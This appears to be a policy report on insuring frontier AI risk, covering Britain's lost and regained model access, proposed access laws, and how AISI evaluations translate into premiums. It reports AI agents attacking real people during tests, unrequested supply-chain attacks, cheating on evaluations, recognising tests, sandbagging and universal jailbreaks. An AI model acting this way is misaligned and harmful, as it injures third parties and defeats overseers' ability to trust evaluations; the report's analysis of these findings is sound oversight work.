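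Narayan announced on 12 October that Britain had kept its access. He credited talks with the US government and developers, including a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, presented the announcement as a reversal of US policy. But the only model Narayan is reported to have named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the White House request had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear from the coverage whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

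Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, from Politico's report to the first news of the reversal. For Mythos 5.1, at least 41 days passed between its release and Narayan's speech. That is about a third of the four months that a generation of frontier models lasts, by the estimate used earlier. An insurer that relied on AISI's tests to cover Anthropic during those weeks would have been using results for an older model.

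### AISI's November letter and the government's response

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned the prime minister on 29 November that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this was accelerating. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

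These passages matter for access because companies use models internally to help build the next ones. If that work speeds up, more of the risk will arise before AISI has a finished product to test. The warning about safety techniques also affects conditions of cover, because insurers usually reward precautions they know will work, and AISI's directors do not think anyone has shown that safety techniques will work on future models.

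Burnham's response left access voluntary. He asked companies to be transparent, according to 10 Downing Street, and offered them AISI evaluations, which they can decline. He also wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, the Associated Press reported in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

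### What the Commons committee recommended

Eleven days before AISI's letter, MPs had called for a change in the law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The committee praised AISI's work but found that, while cooperation remains voluntary, a developer can release a model AISI has not seen, keep incidents to itself, or do nothing if AISI disputes its view of a model's safety.

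The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants the bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent verification, pause dangerous training or testing, and delay or forbid deployment. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide what risks society should accept.

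A backstop could use most of this. The rule on material changes would help with models that change within a policy year, and the committee wants safeguards to apply during development, when internal models can already do harm. Separating AISI from the regulator would also let AISI keep its working relationships with developers while the regulator compelled them to comply, which matters if companies become less candid with a body that can punish them. However, "meaningful access" would need a precise definition, because a developer could argue that a week with the ordinary interface qualified, and an assessor trying to estimate severity would disagree.

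Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar view in September. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee found British regulators have no powers to test AI systems before release or to stop the release of those that pose unacceptable risks. The committee called for a single statutory oversight body.

Legislation would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. The business committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. A developer might then delay its British launch to avoid testing. If the US government had forbidden it to share the model, it could not obey both governments.

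### What missing tests do to the premium

Under voluntary access, the developer chooses what evidence the insurer sees. It can submit the models it expects to do well, or submit a model early and make it more capable afterwards. The insurer then has good data on the safer part of its business and little on the rest. If it prices every model from the tests it has, it will charge too little.

In the earlier example, the fair premium was five times as high at odds of 1 in 200 as at 1 in 1,000. Suppose a developer submits a model with the lower risk and withholds one with the higher risk. An insurer that prices the whole firm from the submitted model would charge a fifth of the fair premium for the withheld model alone.

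Charging more when information is missing would be safer. A private underwriter who cannot inspect a building may assume that it has no sprinklers. Similarly, a backstop could give an untested model the worst plausible rating until its developer submits it for testing. That would protect the government's money and might also persuade developers to cooperate.

### Would silence make developers disclose?

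There is an economic argument that developers would share their test results voluntarily. If developers can prove their results, an insurer should assume that any developer withholding them has bad results, because one with good results would have shown them. Consider five developers, A to E, whose chances of causing the earlier example's $6.5 billion loss to the government are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 1,000 a year. Their fair annual premiums are $6.5 million, $13 million, $19.5 million, $26 million and $32.5 million. The insurer can't tell them apart without test results, so it charges every developer that withholds results the average fair premium for that group.

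| Developers still silent | Premium for silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | $19.5 million | A and B |
| C, D, E | $26 million | C |
| D, E | $29.25 million | D |
| E | $32.5 million | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling, and it happens without any law requiring disclosure. Each departure makes the silent group look riskier and raises its premium, until only E remains and the insurer can infer E's risk from its silence.

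The events of September 2026 expose a weakness in the argument, since developers can have reasons for silence that are unrelated to risk. Suppose each developer has an even chance of being unable to submit its model because its government objects, and the insurer cannot distinguish an unable developer from an unwilling one. A, B and C still disclose whenever they can, so they appear in the silent group half the time. D and E now prefer to stay silent. The fair premium for the silent group is

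(½ × (6.5 + 13 + 19.5) + 26 + 32.5) ÷ (½ × 3 + 2) = about $22.3 million.

Developer E saves about $10 million a year by passing as a developer that could not submit its model. Developer A, the safest, pays more than three times its fair premium in a year when its government blocks the test. The insurer still breaks even on average, but it overcharges careful developers and undercharges careless ones, which is the opposite of what a risk-based premium is meant to do.

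Something similar happened with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not publicly explain why AISI had not received the model, and Politico did not report the White House request until more than three weeks after the model's release. Until then, an outside underwriter who read Anthropic's silence as bad news could easily have been wrong.

Even where silence is informative, it changes a developer's behaviour only if three conditions hold. The first is that developers want the backstop. Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsured losses suggests that at least one developer would value more cover. But if Trout is right that governments cannot credibly refuse relief after a disaster, developers may expect help anyway, so a formal backstop would offer them less.

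Refusing access must also cost a developer more than granting it. The best and worst premiums in the example differ by $26 million a year. A developer that earns $1 million a day from a new model would lose $28 million by delaying its launch for four weeks of testing, so it would do better to accept the worst rating and release the model at once. A developer with larger revenues would have even less reason to wait. The government would need a stronger penalty, such as withholding cover, and developers would have to believe the government would impose it.

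Publicity alone seems too weak to secure access. The Financial Times report on Mythos 5.1 named a developer that had not submitted its model, which is roughly what Clark had asked ministers to do in 2024. Burnham faced questions in Parliament the same week. Yet the Cabinet Office stressed that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Britain regained access after talks with Washington, and there is little sign that embarrassment to Anthropic was the cause.

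Finally, the government must be free to refuse cover as a penalty. Britain wants American developers to invest and to keep sharing their models with AISI, so refusing cover to one of them would strain diplomatic relations. Politico's report, relayed in Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, describes companies that had to choose between withholding models from AISI and displeasing the White House. A British insurance discount would have little effect on that choice.

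### Access as a condition of cover

Insurers commonly make inspection a condition of a policy. A backstop could do the same by writing access into the contract, much as bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books. The developer would agree to:

- tell the assessor before it releases a model or gives an internal one access to outside systems;
- supply the model for at least four weeks, both with its safeguards and without them;
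- provide reasoning traces, safeguard data and security information on request;
- report material changes to a model already in use;
- keep logs of incidents and hand them over after a loss.

The contract must also ensure that the assessor tests the same model that the developer sells. The assessor could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, and compare it with the fingerprint of the released version. The assessor would have to check the safeguards around the model separately, because they can change while the weights stay the same.

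Penalties for breaking these terms should increase with the seriousness of the breach. If the only penalty is to cancel the policy, the government will hesitate to use it over a late document, and developers will know this. The government could instead raise the premium for a few missing records, exclude new losses from an untested model, and cancel the policy only for persistent refusal. Excluding one model leaves the rest of the business covered, so the government can more easily carry out the threat.

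Exclusions may leave accident victims unpaid if the developer cannot meet their claims itself, even though the victims did not break the contract. The law could require the backstop to pay victims anyway and then recover the money from the developer. This would make the penalty more credible, since ministers could enforce it without abandoning victims. But after a very large accident, the government could recover only what the developer still had.

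A condition requiring a developer to withdraw an unsafe model would need matching terms in the developer's contracts with cloud providers, because the developer may not control a model that others host. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commons business committee that they would act on convincing evidence of danger from British agencies. OpenAI's representative said that the company could halt a model's deployment or training if it controlled the model, but that it did not always control models that others hosted, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

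### When the insurer and the developer are in different countries

An American backstop for American developers would face few of these problems. The US government already gets priority access to new models, and in June it showed that it could shut a model down within hours. But its review framework is still voluntary. And if the rules stay confidential, private insurers in the lower layers will not know what the reviewers examined. Congress could solve both problems by requiring access in the law that creates the backstop and letting insurers see a summary of the results.

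A British backstop would depend on American permission to test models before release. A contract that treats blocked access as a breach would punish a developer for obeying its own government, but one that excuses every blocked test would give a developer with a worrying model reason to welcome a US government objection. The contract could distinguish a legal order, such as the June directive, from a request like the one reported in September. A company may in theory refuse a request, but few would refuse the White House to keep an insurance discount.

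Suspending cover for the untested model, whatever the reason it was not tested, would be more workable. Older models would keep their cover at the existing price. Britain would not insure a model its assessor had not seen, and the developer would not have to prove its motives. The developer would still lose cover for its new model because of its government's decision, which would give it a reason to lobby Washington for a quicker review. But British businesses might already be using the new model without public cover.

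Britain could not reliably get round a ban by sending testers to the United States, because the June directive covered foreign nationals inside the country, including Anthropic's own staff. Britain could ask CAISI for its results instead, but AISI would need to know which version CAISI had tested, for how long, and with which safeguards removed. Otherwise British taxpayers would be insuring a risk based on a score that AISI could not check. Britain could also rely on a private US evaluator. On the day that Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on the missing British test, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. However, that institute's access also depends on the company's consent, and Washington could restrict what the institute passes to Britain.

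Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, recommend that Britain negotiate access guarantees between governments, and suggest running frontier models locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". A guarantee could limit the length of the American review, after which AISI would receive the model. A copy on British computers would let AISI finish a test even if the developer turned off its own service. But the US government would have to approve the export of that copy, and it could suspend a guarantee during a security scare, when a British insurer would most want to retest the model.

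## What the institutes' tests measure and how precisely

Once a developer has handed over a model, AISI can usually establish whether it can do something dangerous. Its published results are much weaker evidence of how often the model would do it, or of which developer's models are riskier. Some of the most important results are based on ten attempts, and the outcome can depend heavily on how the testers set up the task and counted successes.

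### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts with a threat, such as a criminal using a model to break into a company's network. Testers cannot let a model attack a real company, so AISI built a simulated corporate network (a "cyber range") called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI also uses shorter "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 95 of these narrow tasks, in four tiers of difficulty.

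Biology and chemistry are harder to score because a useful answer can take many forms. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. For longer tasks, such as writing out a laboratory procedure, AISI uses language models to grade the answers out of ten. It checked the grades by trying some of the procedures in a laboratory.

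The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step they call elicitation. A language model only produces text, so they connect it to a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. They also limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, the model may process. Each attempt on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens. If the testers want to know what the model could do if misused, they turn off the classifiers that would block the task.

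A model may take different routes and get different results on repeated attempts at the same task, so AISI repeats most tasks ten times. Scoring can be simple, since the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. On a range, AISI also records how many steps the model completed, which distinguishes a near miss from an immediate failure. Someone has to check the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, because a model can reach the flag by breaking the rules.

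AISI then averages the results and decides what to publish. It withholds the details of its riskiest tasks, and its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that for its first two years AISI mostly shared results within government and with AI companies. A public assessor could therefore work from more evidence than has been published.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

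AISI's tests of capability, of unprompted behaviour and of safeguards each bear on a different part of an expected loss.

| Kind of test | Example of a result | Bearing on losses | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model takes over a simulated network | How much harm a malicious user could do | Whether anyone will use it that way |
| Behaviour | A model attacks a system outside its task | How often harm could start without a malicious user | How often customers create similar conditions |
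| Safeguards | An expert needs seven hours to get past the protections | How much time and skill misuse takes | How many people will try |

Success in a capability test is better evidence than failure. A model that takes over the simulated network has shown that it can, whereas a model that fails may have had a poor scaffold or too few tokens. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network before it reached the equipment, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at industrial attacks. A newer version completed the range the following month.

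Tests that compare people with and without a model come closer to measuring added risk. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) as a group that had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the practical effect depends on how well people do without AI. If 10% would have succeeded without it, about 34% would succeed with it, with a range of roughly 24% to 47%. Someone with a feasible written protocol would still have to complete several more steps to cause a disaster.

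AISI's main finding on safeguards is that they delay misuse but don't prevent it. By late 2025 its testers had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of forbidden request, in every system they had tested. The effort required varied widely. For two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to get past one's biological safeguards and over seven hours to get past the other's. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often weaker, even in the same model. More capable models were not reliably better protected. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (an R² of 0.097), and AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into their defences.

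An underwriter could reward that work, but the comparison of ten minutes with seven hours is rough. Each figure comes from one search, and another team might find an attack in an hour by luck. The seven hours also include the time to invent a new attack, which others could copy in minutes if the inventor published it. The ten-minute result used a publicly known weakness.

A developer's safeguards help less once a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker protection. In 2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Criminals may therefore gain the same capability within the policy year even if an insured developer protects its own model well, although the developer would not be responsible for the resulting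 losses.

### AISI's results in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. According to the same post, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, though Digital Watch had earlier reported 2 of 10.

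The unsanctioned actions on the live internet that CSIS reported came from a different test in July. Models had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a final flag, according to OpenAI. The instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off their cyber classifiers. AISI found that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project and the creation of fake online identities. OpenAI attributes two of the 19 actions to its GPT-5.6 Sol and the others to another company's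 models.

In September AISI examined similar behaviour in a full simulation. TNW reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its classifiers off, completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. The targets were simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

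OpenAI ranked the same two models in the opposite order from AISI. It simulated its own coding tasks and concluded that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks. Both results could be right, because OpenAI simulated ordinary office work and AISI gave the models a cyber task without the usual protections.

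An insurer would need to know how customers divide their use between tasks like those in OpenAI's simulation and tasks like those in AISI's test. If a flag in the simulation is treated as being as serious as an attack in AISI's test, which overstates the seriousness of the flags, Astra would cause more incidents than Sol when more than about 1 task in 320 resembled AISI's test, and fewer below that share. Neither organisation has published the share, so the two tests, though large and careful, don't establish which model would cause more incidents.

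### CAISI's published assessments

CAISI has published much less about the American models that a US backstop would cover. In late 2024, under its original name, it joined AISI in testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped it from publishing model assessments. In July, AISI still posted on its website the two institutes' preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

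That finding may help officials judge how far behind China is, but it is of little use in deciding whether OpenAI or Anthropic should pay more for cover. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them only privately, so outsiders cannot tell from the published record how precise its tests are.

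### How much ten attempts can settle

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but a model with a different true rate could easily have produced the same result. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Under the standard exact method, the lower end is about 7%, the rate at which a model would have a 1-in-40 chance of three or more successes. The upper end is about 65%, the rate at which it would have the same chance of three or fewer. The table applies this method to AISI's results and assumes that the runs are independent.

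| Result | Count | Success or incident rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, lower count | 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| Unsanctioned action on the live internet, several models | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The two intervals for Mythos Preview overlap between 26% and 65%. The newer version is probably better, since it also completed the range that the older one couldn't, but the counts on The Last Ones don't prove it. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six and three about 37% of the time. If an assessor charged two developers different premiums based on such a gap, the difference in premiums would often reflect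 chance.

A difference between two models can be detectable even when their confidence intervals overlap. The percentages in AISI's September simulation match 14 of 48 runs for Astra and 3 of 48 for Sol. If each model did have 48 runs, the intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol. These intervals touch, but if the models behaved alike, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. An assessor should therefore test the difference directly, not only check whether the intervals overlap.

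More attempts would make comparisons between models more precise but would use more computing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, the assessor would need about 42 attempts per model. For rates of 30% and 40%, it would need about 360. At 100 million tokens each, 42 attempts on The Last Ones could use 4.2 billion tokens for one model. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where a result is uncertain and stops where it is already precise. This would save computing on tasks that a model nearly always passes or fails, but ranking models with similar success rates would still take many attempts.

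Ranking several developers also increases the risk of finding differences that don't exist. Five developers make ten pairs. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an assessor testing five equally risky developers would find about one spurious difference in every two rounds. The assessor could require stronger evidence before declaring a difference, but that would take still more attempts.

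Each average on the narrow tasks covers many tasks, so it looks firmer, but it still depends on which tasks were sampled. AISI calculates the standard error, a measure of how far chance might move an average, as the spread of success rates between tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If a tier had 25 tasks and a spread of 40 percentage points, the standard error would be 40 ÷ 5, or 8 points. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch. That 2.8-point gap would be well within an error of that size. In AISI's April post, Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5. Comparing the models task by task would reduce the error, since both would face the same mix of easy and hard problems.

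The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* summarises AISI's results as rough parity between the two models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found a clearer difference, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. But most of those benchmarks test the ability to write code that exploits a weakness, so the pooled result does not show which model would do best at the rest of an attack.

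Some differences between models are large enough to see without much statistical analysis. A tracker published by the security company Gray Swan measured how often models dodged a task's rules to get a better score. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in a request, which succeeded less than 3% of the time. A single rating for Google would depend on which models its customers use and which failing causes larger losses.

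Testers fall furthest short of what an insurer needs when they measure rare events. A model that behaves perfectly in ten attempts could still misbehave up to 31% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an assessor would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the assessor would know only the rate per run in the test. A customer who runs the model a million times a year could still have up to a thousand failures.

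### How the setup changes the result

Running a test more times reduces chance variation but repeats any mistake in the test's design. Elicitation is a common source of such mistakes. AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold for one leading model and raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an ordinary one needed. If testers spend two weeks on one developer's model and two days on another's, part of the difference in scores will come from the difference in the testers' effort.

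A fixed token limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates cyber time horizons, which estimate the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Those tasks each take an expert eight hours or more, though AISI has timed few people on them.

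Test recognition is a more awkward problem, because a model may behave differently once it detects a test. In April 2026 AISI ran an open-source agent inside its own test environment and found that the agent could identify AISI by name, infer who was operating it and reconstruct part of AISI's research history. OpenAI has found that its models get better at recognising tests with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models can recognise a test from inconsistent answers by simulated tools or from suspiciously convenient obstacles.

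Infobae describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI that compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test with how they handled similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

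The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test measured whether they respected warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions, which called for the opposite response. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, an assessor that does not know whether test recognition raises or lowers scores cannot correct for it by adding a standard safety margin.

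Models could also fail dangerous tasks on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for reasoning about sandbagging and found none, although a few models noticed the test and acted differently. The search could miss a model that sandbagged without writing down its reasoning. AISI showed that models can sandbag when told to, and its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task.

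The same uncertainty affects the July incident. Axios reports that AISI does not know when the agents understood they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. A model that attacks someone because it thinks the target is imaginary may behave differently in deployment. This is only partly reassuring for an insurer, since a real attack causes the victim the same loss whatever the model believed.

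AISI's simulated ranges also had no defenders trying to stop the attack and did not penalise models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had gained entry, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Most of the largest losses would presumably come from well-defended organisations, so the existing ranges are least informative about the attacks that could cost the backstop the most.

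Private testers have tried other designs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tasks that use current commercial software and hardware in which nobody has planted a weakness. These tasks are closer to what a real attacker faces, but a model may fail only because there is no weakness to find. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in a November paper that single questions and refusal rates may mislead, because a user can gradually lead a model towards a dangerous answer over a long conversation.

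OpenAI also uses AI agents with large computing budgets to search for misbehaviour by its models. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, these audits find problems that fixed tests miss, but the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not measure how often the problems occur in use. An assessor could use such audits to decide which failures to cover or forbid, but would need other evidence of their frequency.

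### What to count as a success

In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least some of the time. It defines cheating as pursuing the goal through out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden actions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers have to decide whether a model that reached the goal by cheating has passed.

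How testers count cheating can affect a result more than any other source of error. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take humans. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheated runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

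How an insurer should count runs in which the agent cheated depends on what it is estimating. In an estimate of useful ability, they should count as failures, because a company that hires an agent to write software has not received what it paid for if the agent faked the result. In an estimate of misuse, they might count as successes unless the shortcut existed only in the test, because a criminal breaking into a bank doesn't care whether the agent broke the rules. The attempts to cheat are also evidence about the agent's behaviour, and an assessor should report them separately from the score.

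A backstop would have to set these rules before testing begins. Otherwise a developer that received a poor rating could ask for a recount under whichever rule suited it, and the assessor would have no agreed reason to refuse. The rules would need to cover abandoned runs, technical faults and changes of scaffold as well as cheating.

### When results expire

The two Mythos Preview results are about a month apart and come from different versions of the model under the same name. AISI notes that its estimates can change noticeably with a later version, even without a new release. Larger changes soon follow with new releases. AISI published its simulation of supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (discussed in Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*). The September figure of 29.2% may be too high or too low for GPT-6.2 Astra.

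After the July incident, AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For about two months, an insurer would have had no new results of that kind, even though the models were changing. The new restrictions may also make later scores hard to compare with earlier ones, because the agents can no longer use the internet in the same way.

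Claims data also go out of date, and usually faster. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows about sixfold in a year, and large claims often take more than a year to settle.

Tests can detect a danger before it has produced any claims. No model could complete AISI's expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025, so losses from 2024 would have shown no sign of that ability. AISI measured a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced the model and long before a useful claims record could exist. Despite its errors, that result would have given an underwriter reason to review the terms of cover at once.

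Insurance claims would still be useful for checking the tests. If models that often make unrequested attacks in simulation later cause more insured losses than other models, the assessor can give the simulation more weight. If they don't, it can redesign the test. For this comparison, AISI or CAISI would need to keep the results for every version of every insured model, and insurers would need to record which version was running when each loss occurred.

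## From test results to a premium

AISI's tests can help a government judge which developers should pay more for cover, but they are much less help in setting the dollar amount. Most of the uncertainty in that amount comes from things that model tests don't measure, such as how many people will attempt an attack and how much damage a successful one would do. Risk models, expert surveys and insurers' loss estimates could fill part of the gap. Alternatively, a government could charge every developer the same premium and rely on conditions of cover instead.

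### The parts of a premium

An insurer adds three things together to set a premium:

Premium = expected loss + charge for uncertainty + expenses

The expected loss is the average annual payout. The charge for uncertainty pays the insurer for the chance that its estimate is too low and for the capital it holds for a bad year. Expenses include the assessor's work, estimated earlier at about $3.2 million a year per developer.

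For a loss *L* and a layer that starts at *a* with a limit of *l*, the earlier rule for payouts becomes

Payout = min(max(*L* − *a*, 0), *l*)

If a layer starts at $20 billion and pays up to $30 billion, a $35 billion loss costs the government $15 billion. A loss half that size costs it nothing, and one twice that size costs it the full $30 billion.

The next table assumes that a disaster reaching this layer uses half of it on average. The chances are also assumed, since nobody has a reliable estimate. The last column adds a charge for uncertainty of four to six times the expected loss, which is what Reti and Weil expect investors in AI catastrophe bonds to demand. They base this range on older catastrophe bonds, where the multiple has been roughly two to five, and higher for unfamiliar risks.

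| Assumed annual chance of reaching the layer | Expected loss a year | With the investors' charge added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1.5 million | $7.5 million to $10.5 million |
| 0.1% | $15 million | $75 million to $105 million |
| 1% | $150 million | $750 million to $1.05 billion |

A government could accept a smaller charge than investors do, because it can borrow after a disaster instead of setting money aside beforehand. But a very large AI disaster could reduce tax revenue just as claims arrived, so the charge should probably not be zero.

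The price varies a hundredfold between the top and bottom rows, and it will take a long time to learn from experience which row is right. At 95% confidence, three years without a disaster would rule out only annual chances above about 63%. Ruling out a 1% annual chance would take about 300 years without a disaster, even if the technology stayed the same throughout.

### The chain from a model to a claim

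Breaking the expected loss into smaller links makes it easier to see which ones a test could improve. The table covers a case of deliberate misuse, such as a criminal group using a model to attack a power grid. All the values are assumptions.

| Link | Assumed value | What the institutes' tests add |
|---|---|---|
| People or agents able to cause the harm | 1,000 | Some evidence, from tests of people with and without a model |
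| Attempts each makes in a year | 0.01, or one a century | Little for people; some for agents that act unprompted |
| Chance of success, given the model and its safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | The most, from tests of capability and safeguards |
| Damage from a success | $50 billion | A rough idea of the worst case |
| Share legally recoverable from the developer | 70%, or $35 billion | Nothing |
| Share that reaches the layer | $15 billion of the $35 billion | Nothing |

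Multiplying the first three links gives a 0.1% chance of a successful attack each year. Multiplying that by the $15 billion payout gives an expected loss of $15 million a year, as shown in the middle row of the earlier table.

How courts assign liability can matter as much as anything about the model. If they held the developer responsible for 40% of the damage instead of 70%, it would owe $20 billion and the government's layer would pay nothing. A technical assessor cannot predict how judges will treat a developer whose model a criminal misused. The law that creates the backstop could settle much of this in advance. Trout and colleagues argue that holding developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of fault (strict liability) would let insurers concentrate on the risk from the technology.

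An underwriter also can't price a layer from average damage alone. If four out of five disasters left the developer owing $10 billion and the fifth left it owing $135 billion, the average would still be $35 billion, but only the fifth would reach the layer, and it would use up the full $30 billion. The average payout would fall from $15 billion to $6 billion, and the expected loss from $15 million a year to $6 million. The underwriter therefore needs the chance that damage will exceed each level, which it would normally get by simulating thousands of possible disasters.

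### How errors combine

Suppose that the number of attempts and the damage are each uncertain tenfold, so that the true value could be ten times higher or ten times lower than the estimate. The chance of success is uncertain threefold, and the other links are known exactly. If the three errors are independent, they partly offset one another. The usual way to combine them is to take the logarithm of each factor, square it, add the squares, and take the square root:

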